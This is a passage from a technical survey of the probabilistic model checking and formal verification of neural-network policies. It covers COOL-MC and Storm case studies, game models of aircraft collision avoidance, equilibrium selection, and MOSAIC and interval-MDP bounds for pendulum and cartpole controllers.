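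Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid. It could check the chain for that grid and for the 11 × 11 grid. COOL-MC still built the chain for the 12 × 12 grid, but Storm failed to check it.

The size of the chain depends on how many actions the policy leaves unused and how widely chance scatters the system after each action. In the taxi model, each chosen action leads to about two possible next states on average, and the taxi follows only a few routes. In the obstacle model, each chosen action leads to about 29. The chain for the 10 × 10 grid has exactly 100³ states, one for each way of placing the agent and two obstacles on 100 squares. The policy avoids none of these states, because the obstacles wander everywhere regardless of what it does. It reduces only the number of transitions, to about a quarter, by keeping one action per state instead of four. That reduction let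 Storm check two more grid sizes, 10 × 10 and 11 × 11.

Time is the other limit. On the 10 × 10 grid, building the chain took about 3 milliseconds per state. At that rate, building it for the six-variable traffic model from earlier would take about a year and a half if the controller could reach all 16 billion states.

Verification takes much longer when the policy is slow. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used small language models as policies and turned each state into a written prompt. Verifying a frozen-lake puzzle with 17 states took more than four hours with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before it answers, but less than a second with a conventionally trained network. On the stock market model, verification with the same language model hit the five-hour time limit. The method also requires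 fixed random seeds, so that a prompt always produces the same action. The result may not hold for a deployed model that samples its answers freely.

The chain is smallest relative to the full MDP in a study of blood banks. Platelets keep for about five days, and a blood bank must decide every weekday how many to order. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a network for this task and found that a blood bank following its policy runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029. The chain has 5,209 states and about 42,000 transitions. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions, since it includes every combination of stock levels and ages, most of which this policy never produces.

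Storm could still check that full MDP, and it found a policy that runs out with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the bridge study, a bridge fails with probability 0.035 under the trained network and 0 under the best policy. An obvious objection is that nobody needs to verify the network if the full MDP fits into memory, because Storm can then compute a better policy. Gross replies that the full MDP soon becomes too large as the model gets more detailed, while the chain remains manageable for longer. The obstacle grids support this, but there the chain remained manageable for only two more grid sizes than the full MDP.

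### Several networks taking turns

The gain can be much larger when there are several agents. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends COOL-MC to games in which each player has its own network. The state includes a variable for whose turn it is, and a small wrapper program runs that player's network. Together the networks act as a single policy, so the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

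One test was a gambling game where each player repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky option. Each player may be in or out of the game, so the number of combinations doubles with every player added. The largest full MDP that Storm could check had 23 players and 100,663,296 states. With 100 players, the chain produced by the trained policies has 100 states, and the analysis took about five minutes. Trained players who never take the risky option stay in the game, so they reach almost none of the combinations. The size of the analysis is then limited by the time needed to run the networks.

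The other main test was a battle between two Pokémon, where attacks can miss and damage is partly random. For a full battle, Storm ran out of memory on the MDP, and COOL-MC did not finish within 24 hours, but COOL-MC could analyse late stages of the game. When both sides have 20 hit points and one healing potion is left, the chain has 6,720 states, and the first player uses the potion with probability 0.65. The full MDP for this stage has over 31 million states, and Storm ran out of memory on it too.

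These probabilities hold only when every player uses the network that Gross trained for it. If the second player switched to another strategy, the battle could enter states that the chain does not contain. A claim about all possible opponents requires a model that includes every choice the opponent could make, which adds back many of the states that the chain left out.

### What the probability covers

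For a given network, initial state and query, COOL-MC returns the queried probability in the supplied MDP when the network makes every choice. The result has no sampling error and, unlike the bounds for the one-metre cells, is not a loose upper bound. The remaining error comes from the solver. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) allows a margin of 10⁻⁴ for this error, but the examples of early stopping show that it can be larger with default settings.

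In that study, language models wrote the weights of small networks directly, without any training, and COOL-MC checked the results. Ranking three of these networks by their share of good decisions would have put them in the wrong order, because the result depends on which states a policy reaches. Two networks for the taxi model chose an optimal action in only 39% of all states, yet they completed two jobs with probability 1 because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. Another network chose well in 98.4% of states but had probability 0 of meeting its requirement, which was to finish both jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel.

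The same study shows that a correct result for one task may not hold for a longer one. Six networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross changed the model to require three jobs, four networks still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. The first check could not have detected these failures because its chain ended as soon as the second job was done.

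A policy can also have a failure probability of 0 without being able to reach its goal. In the frozen-lake puzzle, one language model never fell into the water, but its chain had only four states and the goal is six moves from the start, so it could not have reached the goal either.

The result also does not account for anything the MDP leaves out. The platelet model caps daily demand at 20 units, which demand would exceed on about one Wednesday in 10,000, given the model's assumed Wednesday average. The model's sequence of events creates a more serious gap. Each day's delivery arrives before the next stock count, so if demand exceeds the stock before the delivery arrives, some patients go without platelets, but the next count is still above zero. The query does not register this as a stockout, so the 2.9% excludes such shortages. In the bridge study, Gross took some of the deterioration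 rates from earlier work and constructed the rest artificially, so the 3.5% is not an estimate for any real bridge.

Platelets and taxi jobs at least come in whole numbers. With a continuous system, the midpoint problem from the wall example returns.

COOL-MC can handle a limited version of this problem, in which the network receives imprecise readings. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, COOL-MC allows every action the network would choose at any of the three. The model becomes an MDP again, and its minimum and maximum give the best and worst cases for the taxi. In the model, the tank still holds a whole number of units, so this method covers errors in the reading but not the states between grid points.

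### A benchmark for treating sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, and it can cause organs to fail. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies a public benchmark MDP based on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Almost all of its 717 states represent clusters of patients in a similar condition. In each state, the policy chooses one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

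Gross first checked the full MDP, which is small enough to check directly. Depending on the policy, a patient survives with probability between 0.633 and 0.875. No policy can bring the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 0.443, where "severe" means a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard scale for organ failure.

Gross then trained a network to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had computed. A second round used trial and error, with a filter that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. As expected after this training, the network reaches the maximum survival probability of 0.875. Its chain still has all 717 states, because a treatment can lead to about 49 different states on average. The number of transitions falls from 112,821 to 35,045.

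The reason Gross gives for using COOL-MC here is the labels. The PRISM file identifies each state by a number, which is enough for a query about survival, but a query about organ failure also needs the state's 47 medical measurements. Writing them all into the file makes it several gigabytes, and the model checker runs out of memory before it has loaded the model. COOL-MC stores the measurements separately and looks them up whenever it runs the network or decides whether a state gets a label such as "high SOFA". Because the model is small, it was also possible to confirm that the network's results lie within the limits for all policies. Storm's optimal policy is only a table of state numbers and treatments, whereas a network that reads measurements can at least be applied to a patient who is not in the table.

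States can also be labelled with the treatment the policy chooses. Using these labels, Storm calculated that 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or blood-pressure drugs, and that 10.3% receive the maximum dose of both at some point. Gross also shuffled the values of each measurement in turn to see which one changed the network's decisions most often. In 93.4% of states, it was the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours. The network may therefore have learned to continue from the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This works in the benchmark, where past doses and condition are correlated, but it could fail elsewhere, and the survival probability does not reveal this risk.

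The survival figure also suffers from the midpoint problem, because COOL-MC runs the network only on the average of the patients in each cluster. Real patients differ from that average, and the network may choose another treatment for them. The transition probabilities come from hospital records from 2001 to 2012, so they reflect the practice of that time. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats their warning.

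## Two aircraft as players: unfolding a game with neural networks into a tree

The probability computed for the Pokémon battle was valid only if both players followed their trained networks. A system that keeps aircraft apart must work with pilots who make their own decisions. Yan and colleagues therefore modelled two aircraft whose neural networks only advise the pilots, who are free to choose their own actions.

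### Nine networks and two pilots

The advice comes from VerticalCAS, a system that recommends climbing or descending. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Once per second it takes four inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rates of both aircraft, and the number of seconds until they lose their horizontal separation.

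The system has nine networks, one for each advisory that it might have issued a second earlier. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 nodes and gives a score to each of the nine possible advisories. The pilot receives the advisory with the highest score, and the model then offers two accelerations:

| Advisory | Accelerations (feet per second squared) |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −3 or +3 |
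| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | −9.33 or −7.33 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more | +7.33 or +9.33 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute | −11.7 or −9.7 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute | +9.7 or +11.7 |

The pilot can also ignore the advisory and not accelerate. Each pilot has a trust score from 1 to 4. The score normally rises after the pilot follows an advisory and falls after the pilot ignores one, but with a small probability it stays the same. In the model, zero acceleration always counts as ignoring the advisory, so a pilot who flies straight on after "clear of conflict" also loses trust.

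Yan and colleagues call such a model a neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game. Each agent has finitely many states of its own, here combinations of a trust score and an advisory, but the environment is continuous. One round works as follows:

1. A neural-network classifier turns the exact state of the environment into one of finitely many observations for each agent, here an advisory.
2. All agents choose an action at the same time, from those that their observation allows.
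3. Each agent's own state changes with known probabilities, and the environment changes according to a fixed formula.

For the aircraft, let h be the altitude of the second aircraft relative to the first, v₁ and v₂ the climb rates, and a₁ and a₂ the accelerations. After one second the relative altitude is

h′ = h − (v₁ − v₂) − ½(a₁ − a₂)

Only the trust scores are random, and they count towards the pilots' rewards but do not move the aircraft. The analysis therefore produces altitudes and expected rewards, not a probability of collision. The model also assumes that both pilots know the full state, including each other's trust score, whereas a real pilot knows much less.

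### Solving a tree from the end

Because altitude and speed are continuous, Yan and colleagues unfold the game into a finite tree from one exact starting state. With three possible accelerations per pilot, there are nine joint moves each second, and each can lead to up to four combinations of trust scores. The program runs the networks on the exact numbers at every node, so it needs no assumptions about the networks' size or type.

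Backward induction then solves the tree from the last step to the first. Suppose one pilot wants to avoid a crash and the other, the intruder, wants to cause one. The value of a node n is the lowest crash probability that the pilot can guarantee from there:

V(n) = min over p of max over b of Σ p(a) · Σ P(n, a, b, n′) · V(n′)

Here a is a move by the pilot, b is a move by the intruder, p gives the pilot's probability of choosing each a, and P(n, a, b, n′) is the probability that the two moves lead from node n to node n′. The outer sum runs over the pilot's moves and the inner sum over the next nodes. At a leaf, the value is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise.

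A simplified two-step game shows the calculation. In the first second, the pilot and the intruder each either climb or fly level. If both climb, they reach node X. If only the intruder climbs, they reach node Y. If only the pilot climbs, they are safe. If both fly level, they reach X with probability 0.6 and are otherwise safe.

At X, the networks allow both of them to climb or descend, with these crash probabilities:

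| At node X | Intruder climbs | Intruder descends |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot climbs | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pilot descends | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A pilot who always climbs can face a crash probability of 0.9, and one who always descends can face 0.7. Suppose the pilot climbs with probability p. The crash probability is 0.3 + 0.6p if the intruder climbs and 0.7 − 0.6p if the intruder descends. Both equal 0.5 at p = 1/3, so the value of X is 0.5.

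At Y, the advisory allows the pilot only to descend. The crash probability is 0.1 if the intruder climbs and 0.2 if it descends, so the value of Y is 0.2.

The first second now has a table of its own, with these values in place of the later nodes. The last entry is 0.6 × 0.5:

| At the start | Intruder climbs | Intruder flies level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot climbs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pilot flies level | 0.2 | 0.3 |

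The same calculation gives p = 1/6 and a crash probability of 0.25. If the pilot follows this strategy, no intruder in this model can raise the crash probability above 0.25. For tables with more moves, the software solves a linear program, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022).

If the intruder could see each of the pilot's moves before responding, randomising would no longer help the pilot, and the value would rise from 0.25 to 0.42. *PRISM-games 3.0* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in a game of investors against a stock market. When the players took turns, the market could react to the investors' choices, which made the investors' profits artificially low.

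The intruder's aims matter even more. If both pilots want to avoid a crash, one can climb while the other flies level, and the crash probability is 0. This is an equilibrium, since neither can improve on it alone, but it does not protect either pilot if the other deviates anyway. If the intruder is hostile, both climb in the first second and reach X, where a cooperative plan would again have the pilot climb and the intruder descend. If the pilot follows that plan but the intruder climbs, they crash with probability 0.9.

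PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM for stochastic games, can answer both kinds of query. For opposing players, it solves a matrix game at each state, using a table like the ones above. For players with separate goals, each entry in the table needs two numbers, one per player, and the game is called a bimatrix game. Solving a bimatrix game takes longer because the program has to find all the equilibria at a state before it can choose the best. On a model of two robots crossing a grid, with 159,202 states, a worst-case query took 114.5 seconds and an equilibrium query took 1,080 seconds. The program has handled models with more than 3 million states, but it accepts only discrete ones, so Yan and colleagues first built the aircraft tree and then translated it for PRISM-games.

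### Four seconds of flight

The main case study starts with the second aircraft 50 feet above the first. The upper aircraft is climbing at 5 feet per second and the lower one is descending at the same rate, so they are already moving apart. They are two, three or four seconds from losing their horizontal separation. The state counts and times in this table are for the version in which both pilots' trust scores change at random:

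| Seconds left | States | Time to build | Time to solve (Nash) | Time to solve (correlated) | Altitude gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.07 s | 82 ft |
| 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 123 ft |
| 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 26.7 s | 5.8 s | 199 ft |

The equilibria described so far are Nash equilibria, in which the players choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, they can coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring it. Finding the best correlated equilibrium at a node only requires solving a linear program, which explains the shorter times. Both kinds of equilibrium gave the same altitudes here.

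The two-second result is easy to check. The existing climb rates add 20 feet to the gap, and if both pilots accelerate away from each other at 3 feet per second squared, that adds another 12. The gap is then 82 feet, still within the 100-foot limit even though the pilots followed every advisory.

With four seconds left, the pilots ignore the advisories 20% of the time and finish 199 feet apart. The reward formula gives each pilot points for altitude and trust up to a gap of 200 feet. Beyond that, these points stop and any acceleration loses points for fuel, so the pilots score higher by staying just under 200 feet. The strategy is optimal for this formula, but a pilot or a regulator might value the last few feet differently.

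Yan and colleagues also compared cooperative and hostile pilots using a simpler reward, the altitude gap at a chosen moment. Cooperative pilots reached a safe separation in less time, which an analysis that assumed a hostile intruder would have missed. However, the shorter time can be relied on only if the other pilot cooperates.

Three limits apply to all these results. The first is that the tree covers only one starting state. The networks might issue a different advisory at 51 feet than at 50, and the tree does not contain that case. Covering a range of starting altitudes requires analysing regions of states, which other researchers have done to bound the failure probability of collision-avoidance networks.

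The horizon is also very short. VerticalCAS takes times of up to 40 seconds as input, but the largest tree covers only four. Adding the fourth second multiplied the number of states by 11.5, and at that rate a ten-second tree would have about 85 billion states. Adding that second also multiplied the build time by 340. Because build time grew so much faster than the tree, a better program could probably save a lot of time, but the number of states would still grow as fast.

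The third limit is the pilots' behaviour. Each pilot chooses from only three accelerations, once per second. The model therefore excludes a pilot who reacts half a second late or accelerates at 5 feet per second squared, even if both pilots intend to cooperate.

### Choosing between equilibria

A game can have several equilibria, so an analyst also has to decide which one to report. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* gives an example with three cars at a crossroads. A car scores 5 for crossing safely and −5 for yielding, or −10 if all three yield. In a crash, a car with right of way scores −100 and a car without it scores −1,000. In the equilibrium with the highest total score, the second car yields while the other two cross. In a fairer equilibrium, a shared coin toss decides whether the second car yields or the other two do, so each car averages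 0.

If the second driver is reckless and rates a three-car crash at −4.5, yielding no longer makes sense for that driver when the others are crossing. In the best Nash equilibrium, every car's recommended action then reverses, so the second car crosses and the other two yield.

Yan and colleagues look for the subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest total reward, called social welfare. A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains an equilibrium from every node onwards, including nodes that the players reach only by mistake. Backward induction guarantees subgame perfection, but if it picks the equilibrium with the highest total at each node, the total for the whole game can be arbitrarily bad.

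Their example has two steps. Player 1 first chooses between a route that gives the players (1, −99) and one that leads to a later node, where one equilibrium gives (0, 8) and another gives (5, 2). Backward induction solves the later node first and picks (0, 8), because its total is 8 and the other's is 7. Player 1 would then get 0 at the later node, so it takes the other route and gets 1, which makes the total −98. If backward induction had picked (5, 2), player 1 would have gone to the later node, and the total would have been 7. The −99 could be any negative number, so there is no limit to the loss.

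Finding an exact solution requires solving for all the nodes together. The program writes one large optimisation problem whose unknowns are the players' probabilities and expected rewards at every node, with constraints that rule out profitable deviations. With three moves per pilot, each decision point adds eight unknowns: six probabilities and two expected rewards. A four-second tree with nine branches per node has 820 decision points and 6,560 unknowns, before counting any random changes in trust. The problem is also nonlinear because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown rewards.

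"Frozen subgame improvement" is a cheaper approximation that works in rounds:

1. Find any subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction.
2. Choose one path through the tree and freeze the strategies and rewards everywhere else.
3. Find the best equilibrium that changes only the nodes on this path.
4. Repeat with another path, for a fixed number of rounds.

In the example, a path through the later node lets the method change both decisions at once, so it can switch to (5, 2) and reach the total of 7. Each round ends with an equilibrium, and the total never falls, but the method may stop before it finds the best equilibrium.

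Yan and colleagues demonstrated the improvement over backward induction on a game in which two cars look for parking spaces on a small grid. Under the backward induction strategy, one car collected a bonus and then had no time left to park. Under the improved strategy, both cars parked and the total reward was higher. That model had only 258 states and no neural network, since the cars knew their exact positions. The published times for the aircraft are for backward induction alone, so the pilots may have better equilibria than those in the table.

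### Regions where the network's output is constant

A tree has to be rebuilt for every new starting state. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) covers all starting states at once by dividing the continuous space into regions. Its method is for players with directly opposing goals.

Another example is a parking game, this time with continuous positions. Two vehicles move around a 4-by-4-unit square, and a classifier assigns each position to one of 16 unit cells. One vehicle tries to park and the other tries to crash into it. The method starts with regions in which the classifier's output and the rewards are constant. Each vehicle can be in any of the 16 cells, which gives 256 regions for each of the two parking spaces the first vehicle might be heading for.

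These regions are too coarse to predict the next step. A vehicle moves half a unit at a time, so moving left takes it into the next cell from 2.3 but not from 2.7. The program therefore splits the cell at 2.5. A region's preimage is the set of states from which a move leads into that region. The program finds the new boundaries by calculating preimages for every pair of actions.

In each round of value iteration, the program first splits the regions until all the states in each piece move to the same region under the same actions. It then picks one state in each piece, solves the matrix game there and assigns the resulting value to the whole piece. Unlike the midpoints on the road to the wall, the chosen state can justifiably represent its piece, because all the states in a piece have the same observation, the same rewards and next states of equal value.

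The drawback of splitting is that it creates many more regions. In the parking game, the 4 × 4 grid for each vehicle became an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 4,096 regions per parking space instead of 256. The program took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. The splitting stopped at 8 × 8 because two half-unit steps make exactly one cell, so further preimages fell on existing boundaries. With steps of 0.3 units, the boundaries would be 0.1 apart, giving 40⁴ (about 2.6 million) regions per parking space.

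The method also restricts the network and the environment. It can represent the regions exactly, as shapes with flat sides, if the network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the environment's state changes by a piecewise linear, invertible function. Yan and colleagues showed the initial regions for a network with ten hidden neurons, but they solved the game only with a simpler classifier whose boundaries are grid lines.

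The result is a discounted reward, so it cannot be read as a crash probability either. Each reward counts for only 60% as much as it would have one step earlier, so a crash after ten steps carries about 0.6% of its full weight. In some positions where the vehicle cannot avoid a crash before reaching its space, the computed strategy only delays the crash.

### Unrolling the network

Akintunde and co-authors had earlier analysed the two-aircraft scenario by writing the networks as constraints. Yan and colleagues contrast this approach with their own tree. In this line of work, the environment can respond in several ways, but the responses have no probabilities. The analysis determines whether any sequence of responses leads to a crash within k steps.

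Each ReLU, with input x and output y, is encoded using a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. If δ = 1, then y = x and x ≥ 0, and if δ = 0, then y = 0 and x ≤ 0. The program writes these conditions for every ReLU, copies the network for each step, connects the copies through the equations of motion, and adds the condition that a crash occurs. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which contain both continuous and whole-number variables, then searches for values that satisfy all the conditions. If there are none, no crash is possible within k steps.

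Unlike the tree, this method covers a continuous range of starting states in one calculation. But the amount of work now depends on the size of the network. One VerticalCAS network has 315 hidden nodes, so two aircraft need at least 630 switches per second of flight, and the number of combinations the solver may have to try grows exponentially with the number of switches. If the solver proves that no crash is possible, the crash probability is 0, whatever the odds of each response. If it finds a crash, we learn only that one is possible, because the model contains no odds.

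*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended the approach to several agents with memory. Such an agent uses a recurrent network, which carries some numbers from one step to the next, so the state must include them. The program first calculates a range for every value in the network, which is fast but imprecise. If the range for a ReLU's input contains no negative values, or no positive ones, the ReLU's switch has only one possible setting and the solver can ignore that switch.

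Hosseini and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander in wind, to check whether it stays nearly upright. The 2019 method by Akintunde and co-authors took over two hours to check five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second limit at six. The new method checked ten steps in about 400 to 550 seconds.

An invariant can sometimes make a finite horizon unnecessary. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave, so if every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues used an invariant to prove that one network keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. Their proof covers a simplified cart, with piecewise linear approximations replacing the sines and cosines in the true equations. No method can settle every unbounded question of this kind, because the general problem is undecidable.

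Depth becomes a problem again with more agents. In a game where two or four agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, Hosseini and colleagues checked horizons of up to nine steps, and the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

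## Pendulums and carts: replacing points with regions and intervals of probability

The tree for the two aircraft covered a single starting position. A pole that may start at any angle near upright has infinitely many starting positions. Bacci and Parker's program MOSAIC bounds the failure probability for whole regions of them. It handles networks that always choose the same action in the same state, so all the randomness comes from faults in the machinery.

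They tested it on two standard reinforcement learning tasks. In the pendulum task, the network pushes a pivoting pole left or right to keep it upright, and the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity. In cartpole, the pole stands on a cart that the network drives left or right, so the state also includes the cart's position and velocity. In both tasks, the pole cannot recover once it tilts past a certain angle, and a "sticky" actuator carries out each action twice with probability 0.2.

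### Finding the actions in a box

MOSAIC describes a region as a box, with one interval for each variable. To predict where the states in a box go next, it needs to know which action the network chooses in each part of the box. In the wall example, we knew that the network's choice changed at 2.6 metres. A trained network doesn't come with a list of such thresholds, so MOSAIC looks for them with a branch-and-bound search. For the action "push left", it works like this:

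1. Add a layer to the network whose output is negative if the network pushes left and positive if it does anything else.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on that output over the whole box.
3. If the upper bound is below 0, the network pushes left everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above 0, it does so nowhere.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half across its longest side and repeat the test on both halves, down to a minimum size.

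A piece that is still undecided at the minimum size has to keep every possible action as an option, or the final bound would not be sound.

The bounds in step 2 are quick to compute, but the ReLUs make them imprecise. If a ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the program allows any output y that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). For inputs between −1 and 1, this allows outputs of up to 0.5 at x = 0, where the real output is 0. If the input range is cut at 0, the ReLU always returns 0 in one half and always returns its input in the other, so the program can represent it exactly in each half. In smaller boxes, more of the ReLUs fall into one of these two cases, so the bounds are tighter.

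### From boxes to a failure bound

Each box becomes a state of an MDP, and each piece of the box becomes one of the adversary's options. Suppose the search has divided a box into two pieces. In one of them the network pushes left, which leads to box A with probability 0.8 and, if the actuator sticks, to box B with probability 0.2. In the other it pushes right, which leads to C or D with the same probabilities. If the failure bounds for the remaining steps are 0.05 for A, 0.4 for B, 0 for C and 0.3 for D, the options are worth

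push left: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12

push right: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

and the bound for the whole box is 0.12.

MOSAIC computes each new box from the equations of motion using interval arithmetic, whereas the cells on the road to the wall came from a fixed grid. It stops at the horizon or when a box touches the failure region, and any box that touches the region counts entirely as failed. PRISM then computes the maximum failure probability for each starting box. If this bound is high, MOSAIC can split the box and rebuild the part of the model that follows from it.

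The networks had three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each, and the horizon was seven steps. The pendulum model had up to 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the analysis took about 50 minutes on a desktop computer. Refinement found new starting regions with a failure bound of 0. The cartpole model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adds that most of the cartpole's starting region had bounds close to 0, but a few boxes reached 0.33. MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, so we can't tell whether the pole is in danger there or the boxes are too coarse.

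Seven steps is very short for a controller trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. According to Bacci, the analysis timed out on every longer horizon because the number of boxes grows exponentially. Listing every state to three decimal places instead did no better, taking more than five hours for any horizon beyond six steps.

### When the network itself randomises

In MOSAIC's models, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 are the same in every state, and only the action changes. A network that chooses its actions at random may push left with probability 0.61 at one angle and 0.62 at the next, so the states in a box no longer share one set of probabilities. The sequel, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), therefore uses an interval MDP, which gives each action a range of probabilities. The paper leaves out actuator faults, so the policy is the only source of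 randomness.

Such a network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(a) is the score of action a, the network chooses a with probability

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. Softmax is not linear, so a solver for mixed-integer linear programs cannot bound π(a) directly. Bacci has it bound the scores instead. Each ReLU gets the same 0-or-1 switch δ as in the encoding of the collision-avoidance networks, written here as four inequalities:

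y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ)

Here M is a constant larger than any value that can occur in the network. The program adds the inequalities that describe the region and uses the solver to find the highest and lowest possible score of each action, which takes 2k runs for k actions.

An action's probability rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise. It therefore can't exceed the value that softmax gives when the action's score is at its maximum and the others are at their minimums. Swapping maximum and minimum gives the lower bound.

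### One region worked through

Suppose a network controls a car that follows another car, and can brake or accelerate. In some region of distances and speeds, the solver finds that the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating between −1 and 0. The probability of accelerating is then at most

exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 0.269

and at least

exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(2)) = 0.047

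The probability of braking is accordingly between 0.731 and 0.953. Now suppose that accelerating leads to a region with a failure bound of 0.5 for the remaining steps, and braking leads to one with a bound of 0.02. The adversary makes the car accelerate as often as the interval allows, so the bound for the region is

0.269 × 0.5 + 0.731 × 0.02 = 0.149

This may be much too high, because the solver bounds each score separately. If the score for braking is exactly 2 higher at every point of the region, the network accelerates with probability 0.119 everywhere, and the correct value is 0.119 × 0.5 + 0.881 × 0.02 = 0.077. With two actions, a program could avoid this overestimate by bounding the difference between the scores, since the probability depends only on that difference, but with three or more it depends on several differences at once.

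Splitting the region in half also narrows the intervals. If both scores rise steadily from one side of the region to the other, then in the lower-scoring half the braking score lies between 1 and 1.5 and the accelerating score between −1 and −0.5. The probability interval for accelerating shrinks from [0.047, 0.269] to [0.076, 0.182].

Bacci's thesis prints a different formula for the upper bound, which replaces each of the other scores' lower bounds with 1 minus that bound. In this example, it would cap the probability of braking at 0.5, although the network brakes with probability 0.88. This may be a slip in the write-up, but a program that used the printed formula would not produce sound bounds.

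### Regions with slanted sides

Boxes lose information when variables depend on each other. Suppose a cart starts somewhere between 0 and 1 metre along a track and moves forward at a constant speed between 0 and 1 metre per second. After one second, it is between 0 and 2 metres. It then reverses at the same speed, so one second later it is back where it started, between 0 and 1.

A box records only that the position after the first second is between 0 and 2 and the speed between 0 and 1. This includes a cart at position 0 with a speed of 1, which is impossible, because a cart that fast must have reached at least 1 metre. When this cart reverses, it ends up at −1. The box after two seconds therefore runs from −1 to 2, three times as wide as the range of real positions. Every further trip forward and back widens the box by another 2 metres, which is known as the wrapping effect.

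The 2022 method uses template polyhedra, which can also have slanted sides. The user picks a list of directions, and a region consists of all states x that satisfy

d · x ≤ c(d) for every direction d in the list

where only the limits c(d) differ from region to region. If the directions are just the axes, the regions are boxes. In two dimensions, adding the diagonals gives octagons. An octagon for the cart also records position minus speed, which is still between 0 and 1 after the first second, so it recovers the correct range after the second.

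Slanted sides can also follow the boundaries between the network's actions. Whether a car should brake depends on distance and speed together, so the boundary between braking and accelerating tends to run diagonally, and boxes can only approximate it with a staircase. Bacci needed 450 boxes or 334 octagons to cover one part of the state space for a car-following network, but only 25 regions after adjusting the octagons' slopes to match the network.

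### Choosing where to cut

The user sets a limit on how wide the probability interval for any action may be, and the program splits every region where an interval exceeds it. Running the solver is slow, so the program first samples points in the region and runs the network on them. If the sampled probabilities already differ by more than the limit, it splits the region immediately. Otherwise, it runs the solver to check that the interval is within the limit.

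A good cut puts the points with high probabilities on one side and those with low probabilities on the other. To find one, the program takes the action whose sampled probabilities vary most and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. It then sorts the points along each of the template's directions and tries every cut. For a cut after the k-th of m points, it computes the cross-entropy

H = −(1/m) Σ [ Yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

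where pᵢ is the rescaled probability at point i, and Yᵢ is 1 for the first k points and 0 for the rest. H is small if the points before the cut have values near 1 and those after it have values near 0. Suppose four points in a row have probabilities of 0.60, 0.57, 0.33 and 0.30, which become 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. A cut in the middle gives H = 0.05, whereas a cut after the first point gives 0.60, so the program cuts in the middle.

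If nearly all the points have similar probabilities, the program gives extra weight to the few that differ, so that they still influence the cut. It also sets a minimum width for each piece, because otherwise it sometimes cuts off one thin slice after another.

### Bounds from 0 to 0.63

Bacci tested the method on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, following the car ahead, and the earlier pendulum task, now with the option of not pushing. To save work, the program can point to an old region instead of exploring a new one that lies entirely inside it. This is sound, but it lets the adversary move to any state in the larger region.

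| Task and horizon | Shape | Limit on interval width | Reuse | Regions | Time to build | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | Boxes | 0.1 | yes | 1,727 | 30 min | 0.63 |
| Ball, 20 steps | Boxes | 0.1 | no | 18,890 | 91 min | 0.006 |
| Ball, 20 steps | Octagons | 0.1 | yes | 2,489 | 33 min | 0.0 |
| Car, 7 steps | Boxes | 0.5 | yes | 593 | 29 min | 0.62 |
| Car, 7 steps | Boxes | 0.5 | no | 3,981 | 64 min | 0.17 |
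| Car, 7 steps | Boxes | 0.33 | yes | 1,522 | 85 min | 0.084 |
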